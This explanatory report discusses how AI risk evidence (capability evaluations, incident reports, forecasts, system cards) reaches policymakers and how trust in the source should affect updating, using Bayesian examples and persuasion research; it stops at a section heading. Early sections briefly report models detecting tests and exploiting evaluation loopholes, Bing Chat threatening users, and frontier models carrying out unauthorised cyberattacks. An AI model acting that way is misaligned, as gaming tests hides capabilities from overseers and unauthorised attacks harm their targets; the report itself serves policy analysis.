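# Communicating AI risk evidence to policymakers, and how trust in the source affects its uptake

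## What AI risk evidence is and how it reaches a policymaker

Evidence about AI risk is information that bears on whether artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is and what might prevent it. Most current debate concerns general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, called developers, train the most capable of these models and know the most about them. Universities, government institutes and private testing groups also examine the models. Those that do not sell AI systems count as independent evaluators, although many rely on developers for access.

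Lawmakers, regulators and ministers have to make decisions based on AI risk evidence, but they seldom see the original results. They usually get the evidence from a two-page summary, a witness at a hearing, a newspaper story or a company's announcement, and they judge it partly by who supplied it. Source trust is their judgement of whether the source knows the truth and would report it.

### The main kinds of evidence

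A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, including dangerous tasks. Testers give the model a set of problems, score its answers and often compare the score with that of human specialists. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own field. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cited this result as a sign of how fast biological capabilities were improving. The score measures how well the model answers hard virology questions, not whether an untrained person could use the answers to make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue more generally that simple, portable tests are often poor proxies for real-world effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues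 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

An incident report describes an event outside the intended limits of a test or product in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Such reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because the public has no count of the conversations that went normally. The explanation usually lies in records that only the developer holds. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on the Bing Chat episode. More recent incidents are more serious. The Associated Press (2026) reported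 in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Expert statements reach politicians faster than other evidence of AI risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The remark shows that someone who knows the technology well is worried, but not why. Nobody could check the estimate later, because "really, really badly" has no fixed meaning. It is also unclear whether his interests favour such a warning, since it could lead to regulation of his company but could also advertise the power of its products.

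Forecasts assign probabilities to events that have not happened. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well in fields such as geopolitics, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such figures show more than how far informed people disagree, because there is no past record or theory from which to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. Insurers, by comparison, can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller impacts.

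A forecaster's good track record on other questions does not show that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million predictions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. An official could therefore rely for years on someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers and never learn it from the scores. People who work in forecasting dispute the conclusion that such estimates have no place in policy. They have a point, because an official who rejects every estimate still acts on some guess.

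A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4 that it had added safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A reader can learn from a card what the developer tested and decided, but not which tests it left out or whether an outsider would have obtained the same results. "Could not rule out" means that Anthropic did not know whether the safeguards were needed, so an official would be equally wrong to read the phrase as proof of danger or as reassurance.

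### Who the policymakers are

Legislators write the law and answer to voters. They handle many subjects at once, so a piece of evidence may get only a few minutes of their attention. Their incentives can also conflict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It also relays a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

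Many elected officials do not feel ready to make decisions about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Some 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. The figure for a national legislature today could be quite different, since these were local officials and the survey is now three years old.

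Legislators' staff do much of the reading. An aide who covers AI commonly covers several other subjects too, and often decides which documents the legislator sees.

Regulators carry out existing laws. They usually have more specialists than a legislator's office and more time for each question, but less freedom. A US agency that proposes a rule must consider the public's written comments before issuing the final version, and it needs a record that can justify the rule in court. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A regulator may be unable to use a general warning, even one that impresses a legislator.

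Ministers set priorities for a whole government, often with growth in mind. Two of them introduced the same evidence differently in their forewords to the report by Bengio and colleagues. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, presented a shared understanding of the technology as a way to build trust and enable adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

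The setting in which policymakers receive evidence also affects who can check it. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate released no comprehensive record, so neither the press nor the public could assess the claims. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of later bills, but that is harder to establish, and both had opposed the format from the start.

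### The four stages of uptake

Uptake is what happens to evidence after someone sends it. Evidence is *noticed* when it gets the attention of someone who can act on it, *understood* when that person grasps the finding and its uncertainty, *believed* when they accept it as probably true, and *used* when it informs a decision, including a decision to do nothing. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer, whose history Bommasani and colleagues trace, met difficulties at all four stages.

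Robust studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies kept that research from officials. AI developers can withhold results in the same way, but officials also face the opposite problem of too much material. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that fast publication in AI and weak standards for replicating experiments together leave policymakers with a lot of noise and little signal.

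A 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. From 1966, companies had to print a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The warning didn't give the size of the risk or name the disease, so smokers who read it learned much less than the government and the companies knew.

The tobacco industry worked hardest at influencing what people believed. From 1954, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported research organisations that would call for further study. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. This strategy did not require false data. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models it mathematically, attributes its effectiveness to the way research on difficult, probabilistic questions produces individual results that support more than one position. Suppose that one in five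 small studies misses a real effect by chance. About ten out of fifty studies will then find no effect, and a company can circulate only those ten without saying anything false.

The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but officials responded weakly. Tobacco companies lobbied for a one-line warning label and fought stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The weaker federal rule overrode the states' efforts. Full disclosure came only through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998.

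AI risk evidence now seems to stall mostly at this last stage, at least in Washington. By September 2026 AI developers themselves were issuing warnings, but Congress had not reached a consensus and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) drew the same contrast. The main result that month was a voluntary accord between Trump and six technology executives. Inaction alone does not prove a failure of uptake, which occurs when the evidence plays no part in the decision. A legislature may believe the evidence and still judge a proposed rule too costly.

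### How much evidence a rule needs

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, saying that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. He also asked a group of academics for advice, which led to the California report. In July 2025, many of the same researchers argued more broadly in the journal *Science* that AI policy should rest on credible evidence, and noted that the field lacks the systems that medicine, for example, uses to grade studies. They also want the evidence to be actionable, so that it helps a government see where to intervene.

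For this purpose they recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology such as a search engine already makes possible. Suppose that 5 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and 7 in 100 could with an AI model. The marginal risk is the two extra successes, so a headline about all seven would mislead. The comparison also helps officials choose a remedy. If most of the danger exists without AI, tighter control of biological materials may protect people better than a rule about models. But officials also need to know about the next model, and Casper and colleagues point out that estimates of future marginal risk remain partly speculative.

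Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses the term more strictly. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) reserves it for a new class of risk that demands a fundamental change of policy, and wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand it. He worries about rules based on speculation. He recalls that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but much stronger models later came into use with minimal effects on security. He also saw no meaningful case of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US election. Casado has an obvious stake in the debate, which he acknowledged to Fortune (2024): "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." His description of AI risks as largely hypothetical is less convincing since the cyberattacks of 2026, but his concern about the drawbacks of speculative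 rules still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government which restricts the open release of models owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them, and that a disputed guess is not an adequate explanation.

But some industries have asked for more evidence in order to gain time. The *Science* article itself warns of this, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the institute published a booklet minimising climate risk in 1980, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

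Casper and colleagues are more suspicious. They point out that a 2024 forerunner of the *Science* article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The *Science* version lists such ties. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green's "always" is too strong, because some alarms are false and a call for more evidence can be self-serving and still correct. The tobacco and oil companies were different because they already held much of the evidence they said was missing. It is therefore fair to check whether anyone who asks for more evidence about AI also supports the measures that would produce it.

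Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting duties at once. Critics answer that paperwork is a burden and may lead to heavier rules. The reply is that heavier rules would then be based on what the reports revealed, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is persuasive for light duties, but Casper and colleagues treat the cost of registration as negligible without enough measurement to show that it is.

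This middle ground has considerable support. The *Science* article recommends testing before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. The *Science* article also suggests "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to a particular finding. People can agree on that response even if they disagree about whether the finding will ever appear.

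### Informing and persuading

People who bring evidence to a policymaker may be trying to inform, by including the uncertainty and contrary results the policymaker needs to judge well, or to persuade the policymaker of a particular conclusion. Tran and colleagues use a related distinction from the study of science policy, between an "issue advocate", who brings evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and an "honest broker", who brings evidence that widens the range of options. Advocacy is a normal part of politics, and an advocate's facts may be sound. The danger is that a policymaker who mistakes an advocate for an honest broker will not know to ask what is missing.

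Communication is better judged by whether it moves belief as far as the evidence warrants than by how many officials it convinces or bills it gets passed. By the latter measure, the tobacco campaign was a great success. The better test applies to both warnings and reassurances. An official who hears that a model outscored most virologists should become somewhat more concerned about biological misuse. If the official comes away certain that an attack is near, the briefing has failed, even if the vote goes the way the briefer wanted.

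## How far a report should move someone who doubts its source

How much a worrying result should raise an official's concern depends partly on who reports it. A doubtful source can still be right, so the official should not ignore its report, but should give it less weight than one from a trusted source. Trusting a source means believing both that it knows the truth and that it is willing to report it, and a source may meet only one of these conditions. A university group may publish everything it finds but have access only to an old version of a model, while a developer may have tested the newest version thoroughly but prefer to keep the results to itself. Better access would improve the university group's evidence, but the developer's evidence needs an outside check for omissions.

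In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) varied a source's expertise and bias separately. They asked people to value hypothetical used cars using estimates from advisers who had examined the cars. The advisers differed in mechanical skill, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. Skill gave an adviser's estimate more influence, but a skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend still has a reason to quote a high price.

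### What a name does to the same text

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much a text's named source matters when the text stays the same. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on disputed subjects, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some copies of the submarine article named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source, and others named Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either source could appear on either version, so the students could not guess the conclusion from the name.

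The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Immediately after reading, a net 23.0% of cases had moved towards the article's position (those that moved towards it minus those that moved away) when students trusted the source, against 6.6% when they did not. Distrust had little effect on how well they learned the facts, with 84.0% of quiz answers correct for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. Even among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion if they trusted the source, but only 51% if they did not.

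Four weeks later, the students answered the same questions again without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving them almost level at 12.3% and 14.0%. Hovland and Weiss attributed this "sleeper effect" to the students still remembering much of the content but no longer connecting it with the source. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a similar pattern in a more recent experiment. People rated product claims as less credible if the claims were labeled as coming from an advertisement, but the label had much less effect at a later test.

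A legislator may rightly discount a company's claim at a hearing, then repeat it as fact a month later. Hovland and Weiss expected that reminding people of the source would make them discount the claim again, and had begun an experiment to test this. An aide's note should therefore keep the source, and the reason for doubting it, next to the claim.

The 1951 experiment was small, and its results varied by topic. A net 36% of readers were persuaded when an article was attributed to Oppenheimer and a net 0% when it was attributed to Pravda, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. The readers were students who had to read the articles, whereas officials can ignore what they receive. There was also no anonymous version, so the experiment can't show whether trusted names increased persuasion or distrusted names reduced it. Later research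 supports an immediate effect of source credibility, which a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, estimated at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, the average reader of a credible source ends up more persuaded than roughly 65% of those who read a less credible one.

Hovland and Weiss varied how much readers trusted a source, but not the reason for the distrust. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students learned that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he had a record as an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists.

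Eagly, Wood and Chaiken use the term *knowledge bias* for the lopsided picture of the facts that even a sincere speaker may have after years on one side of an issue. *Reporting bias* occurs when a speaker knows better but says what the audience wants to hear. In their experiment, students found the same speech more persuasive when it went against what they expected from the candidate's background or audience. In AI, a researcher who has spent years looking for dangers may sincerely overestimate them, while a company spokesperson may know the true results but present them too favorably. An official who doubts the researcher should look for a specialist with a different background, and one who doubts the spokesperson should ask for the records.

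### Calculating the change

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a report should move belief. Let D mean that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and R that a source reports that it does. The rule gives the probability of D once the report has arrived:

P(D given R) = P(R given D) × P(D) ÷ P(R)

The probability that the model does *not* have the capability follows in the same way:

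P(not D given R) = P(R given not D) × P(not D) ÷ P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(R), which is hard to estimate, and leaves a simple multiplication:

odds after the report = [P(R given D) ÷ P(R given not D)] × odds before the report

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a source would issue the same warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the warning should not change anyone's mind.

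Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain capability, and an independent tester reports that it does. The tester would report the capability with probability 0.9 if the model has it and 0.1 if it does not. Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and the tester flags 180 of them, but it also flags 80 of the 800 that do not. So 180 of its 260 reports are correct, and the official's probability rises to 69%. The report's likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25.

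Now suppose the report comes from a developer that the official thinks would gain from alarm, perhaps because alarm advertises the product's power. This developer would report the capability with probability 0.95 if it exists and 0.6 if it does not. The report is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the capability exists, and the official's belief that it exists rises to 28%.

The official might instead think the developer would lose from alarm because it would delay a profitable launch. Such a developer would report a real capability only half the time, but would report a false one with probability 0.02. The ratio is 25 and belief rises to 86%, higher than after the independent tester's report. This is the theory behind giving extra weight to a *statement against interest*. The developer conceals more than the tester does, but it has little reason to invent bad news, so the bad news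 it publishes is probably true.

| Source | Reports if the capability exists | Reports if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a report | Belief after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Developer that gains from alarm | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Developer that loses from alarm | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% | 11% |

If a report would make an official more worried, its absence has to make them less worried. *Calibrate Your Ad Response* makes this point with car advertisements. Anyone who expects an ad to raise their opinion of the car, on average, is biased, because they could raise it already. Silence about a model from a developer that likes to raise alarms is as reassuring as a clean result from the independent tester. Silence from a developer that would lose from alarm is much less reassuring. All of this assumes that the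 source has tested the model, since silence from a source that never looked is not evidence.

Both parts of source trust affect the likelihood ratio. The alarm-seeking developer's figures of 0.95 and 0.6, for example, could come from a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags two in ten harmless ones, if the developer published a warning after every positive result and half of the negative ones. If it published honestly, the same test would give a ratio of 4.5 and raise belief to 53%. The suspicion of dishonesty accounts for the gap between 28% and 53%, and an audit of the developer's records could close that gap without a better test.

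A ratio below 1 moves belief away from the report. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) uses a model of rational choice to explain why negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion. An official could reason similarly about a company that mostly attacks its rivals' safest products. Backfire can therefore be rational, but the official would need a good reason to think the company is more likely to issue a warning when the warning is false.

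### Adding a second source

If the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Suppose the official hears first from the alarm-seeking developer, whose report raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.4, a probability of 28%. The independent tester's report then multiplies the odds by 9, to about 3.6, a probability of 78%. The order of the reports doesn't matter. With the tester's report alone, the probability would have been 69%, so the developer's report was useful even though the official distrusts the developer.

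But the calculation works only if the tester's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If the tester used the developer's data, any error or distortion in them affects both reports. Suppose the shared data lead the tester to confirm half of the developer's false alarms, instead of one in ten, and 95% of its true alarms. The tester's ratio then falls from 9 to 1.9, and the final belief is only 43%. If the tester merely repeats the developer's figures, belief stays at 28%. Who picked the tester also matters. The economist Rasmusen explains why listeners should discount an expert chosen or paid by an interested party in much the same way as they discount the party itself.

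An official should ask a second source which parts of the work it did itself. A tester that ran its own tasks on the developer's model adds more evidence than one that only reviewed the developer's results, even if both call their work independent.

### Why interested advice becomes vague

The source discussed so far could only report a capability or stay silent. A developer can also say how dangerous a model is, but its interests limit how precise it can credibly be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who advises a receiver when the two want somewhat different responses. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information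 Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely beforehand. The official wants the response to match the true level, but the developer always wants it to be 10 points stronger. If the official believed exact figures from the developer, the developer would add 10 to them. The official would learn to subtract 10, the developer would add more, and the figures would soon give no information about the danger.

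The developer can still credibly make two vague statements, "below 30" and "above 30". The official responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 15 or 65. A developer that knows the level is 20 would like a response of 30, which is much closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The boundary is at 30 because a developer that knows the level is 30 would like a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

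The official can learn more when the developer's interests are closer to the official's own. If the developer wanted a response only 2 points stronger than the official did, up to five ranges could remain credible. With a gap of 25 points or more, no statement would be credible. The same limit would apply to a developer that wanted a weaker response. Vague language such as "elevated risk" may therefore be the most that a source with a stake in the response can credibly offer, and demanding an exact number will not help if nobody can check it.

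The situation changes when a source's claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. A sceptical listener can then assume the worst about anything withheld, which gives a source whose result is better than the worst a reason to publish it. Test logs that outsiders can inspect bring a developer's report closer to this case, so an official who obtains them does not have to settle how honest the developer is.

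However, an additional source of information can make an expert less informative. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that this can happen when a decision maker has information of their own and the expert has an interest in the decision. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with two advisers, one loyal but less informed and the other better informed but biased. In some cases the leader does best to drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. These results come from simplified models and are no reason for a government to close its testing institute, but they suggest that a government with such an institute should not expect developers to be as forthcoming as they were before.

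### When a biased adviser is useful

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that a rational decision maker may do better to seek advice from someone who shares their leaning than from a neutral adviser. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy: when an adviser known to favour a proposal recommends against it, the objection warns the leader of danger more clearly than a neutral adviser's would.

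For example, suppose an official would restrict AI only if the chance of a dangerous capability exceeded 75%. In the table, a warning from the independent tester raises the official's estimate to 69%, so that warning alone can never change the decision. A warning from the developer that loses from alarm raises it to 86%, which is enough. If the official can consult only one source, that developer is the better choice, even though it will warn in only 116 of 1,000 cases.

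The drawback of this choice is that the developer would say nothing about half of the 200 dangerous models. Whether the official should rely on the developer also depends on whether a 75% threshold makes sense. If missing a dangerous model would cause great harm, the official should act at a much lower probability, and the tester's warning would then be enough.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models how a policymaker chooses an adviser. In the model, a policymaker who only wants to learn whether a project is worthwhile should consult someone who shares her leaning. But if a more sceptical parliament has to approve the project, she should pick someone closer to parliament's view, because members will discount an endorsement from an enthusiast.

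Some evidence suggests that ordinary people make this kind of adjustment. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared what US newspaper readers said about their vote before and after their paper endorsed a presidential candidate in 2000 or 2004. They used each paper's ownership and readership to estimate how likely it was to endorse each candidate. The New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and they estimated that its endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers, compared with about 3% for surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times.

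Knight and Chiang found no sign that newspaper endorsements influenced readers beyond what the endorsements' credibility explained, so readers seemed to filter out the bias. The result weakened when they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow a separate trend, and it lost statistical significance when they judged a newspaper's leaning by all the residents of its area instead of its readers. Readers also know their newspaper's politics from long experience, which few officials have with an AI company.

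### Where the calculation can mislead

People do not hold exact probabilities. An official might put the starting belief anywhere from 10% to 30% and the tester's likelihood ratio anywhere from 3 to 9. The updated belief could then be anywhere from 25% to 79%, a range too wide to be conclusive. The calculation is still useful for comparing sources and showing which assumption a disagreement depends on. For example, two officials who both give a tester a likelihood ratio of 9 but start at 2% and 20% will end at 16% and 69%. Their disagreement comes entirely from their starting beliefs, so they can focus on why those differ.

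People do not necessarily revise their beliefs in this way. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, note that many classic studies found that people resist information that contradicts their views, but that later research has tended to question this. Some resistance comes from motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, and some comes from lack of time. People may go by a source's identity instead of working through its arguments (Chaiken, 1980). This is sensible for an official with only five minutes, but it means discounting good evidence if a distrusted developer has published data that anyone could check.

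A mistake about the source's interest does more damage. As with Amodei's one in four estimate, outsiders often cannot tell whether a warning hurts a developer or helps it. If the official thinks the two developers in the table are equally likely to be behind a warning, the correct figure is 37%, well below the 57% midpoint between 28% and 86%. A developer that gains from alarm issues far more warnings, 670 in 1,000 cases against 116, so a given warning is more likely to have come from that kind of developer. Even a one in ten chance that the developer gains in some hidden way lowers the figure from 86% to 64%. A statement against interest should therefore get full weight only when it clearly hurts the source, as when a company has cancelled a launch.

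Repetition can mislead in a similar way. Suppose five newspapers carry the alarm-seeking developer's announcement and an official counts them as five independent reports. Applying the ratio of 1.6 five times would raise the official's belief to 71%, more than the independent tester's report justifies. The correct figure is still 28%, because the newspapers have added no evidence of their own. People can easily make this mistake without noticing, since they tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* discusses one explanation, that they forget where they first saw the statement and credit it to another source. An aide can guard against this by tracing each story to the original test or announcement and counting that once.

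## Telling dislike of a conclusion from distrust of a source

An official who dismisses a report on AI risk may distrust the people who wrote it, or may not want its conclusion to be true. A minister who has promised a region a new data centre, for instance, has a reason to find fault with any report that could delay it, whoever wrote it. The two reactions look alike to a briefer because in both cases the official calls the report weak and does nothing. But they need different responses, because a more trusted author can settle a doubt about the source but won't remove the minister's reason to object.

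A minister who finds fault with a report because they dislike its conclusion is engaging in motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the idea its standard form in 1990, when she distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Most people have some of each, so they cannot believe whatever they like, but they may check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, build on Kunda's work and point out that scientists also tend to accept results that confirm their hypotheses and pick apart studies that don't.

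### The classic experiments

The most famous evidence comes from a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student saw the result first, then a description of the methods with criticisms. The students rated the studies, and any change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

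Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the one that didn't, while opponents rated the other 1.8 points better. After reading everything, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing groups further apart.

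At first, when the students had seen only the results, the study that found deterrence moved both supporters and opponents towards the death penalty, by 1.3 and 0.4 points respectively, and the other study moved both groups away from it. The groups moved apart only after reading about the methods and criticisms, which seem to have given each side reasons to reject the study it disliked. A long technical annex could have the same effect on an official who dislikes a finding about AI. But leaving the annex out would not solve the problem, because an official who distrusts the source needs it to check the work.

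Taber and Lodge looked for the mental steps behind such reactions in two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They repeatedly told the students to be fair-minded. In one task, students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to open, knowing only which organisation each came from. Those who knew most about politics chose their own side's arguments 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

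In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Those with strong views or good political knowledge generally rated their own side's arguments as stronger, and they spent 25–50% longer reading the opposing ones. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts, and nearly all their comments on opposing arguments were critical.

Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to estimate how much their own views had changed, but Taber and Lodge asked the same attitude questions before and after the task. The most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action became 27% more extreme in their views on average. Knowledge does not protect people from motivated reasoning, and may even help them do it by giving them counterarguments. But all of these participants were students, and experiments with politicians are a better guide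 to how officials behave.

### The rise and decline of the backfire claim

In experiments published in 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people realistic news reports that corrected false political claims. In one experiment, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it had. If this kind of backfire were common, showing evidence of AI risk to a sceptical official could make the official more sceptical.

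Larger experiments suggest that backfire, in which contrary evidence strengthens the belief it challenges, is uncommon. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported finding hardly any backfire in 2019. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) revisited the 1979 death penalty experiment, where every student had read one study on each side, so nobody could tell what effect either study had on its own. Guess and Coppock also gave everyone two reports, but randomly varied whether each one found a deterrent effect, found no such effect or favoured neither side, and then compared the groups.

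In two experiments, opposed political groups tended to shift their views in the same direction after seeing the same material, though they still disagreed afterwards. In the first, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by 0.18 points among liberals and 0.50 among conservatives on a seven-point scale. Each study that found deterrence raised it by 0.30 points among liberals and 0.11 among conservatives, although the last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the second, videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the wage that Democrats preferred by $1.51 and the wage that Republicans preferred by $0.80, while videos arguing against it lowered both by more than a dollar.

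In a third experiment, on gun control, Guess and Coppock found one sign of backfire. It occurred among people who cared little about the issue, whose motivated reasoning should be weakest, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Guess and Coppock also repeated the 1979 version exactly, with 118 people, and got very similar results. Each side preferred the study it agreed with and reported becoming more extreme. The original finding was real, but it concerned how people rate evidence and describe their own reactions, which can differ from how their beliefs change. An official may call a report poor and still change their view because of it. Hostile questions at a hearing are weak evidence that a briefing failed, and asking for the official's estimate before and after the briefing would give better evidence.

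Opinions on policy moved less than beliefs about facts. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' support for the death penalty by 0.26 points, about half its effect on their belief in deterrence. People have other reasons for supporting the death penalty, such as believing that murderers deserve it. Similarly, an official may accept that a model is dangerous and still oppose a rule about it.

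Evidence can still polarise people in some conditions. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence did move some people from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently. *The Fairest Test* describes experiments that tailored counterarguments to each participant's beliefs and concerns. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. If officials react similarly, a briefer has little reason to withhold an unwelcome finding about AI for fear of hardening their views, but good reason to avoid insulting sceptics.

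### Why a fair-minded doubter can look biased

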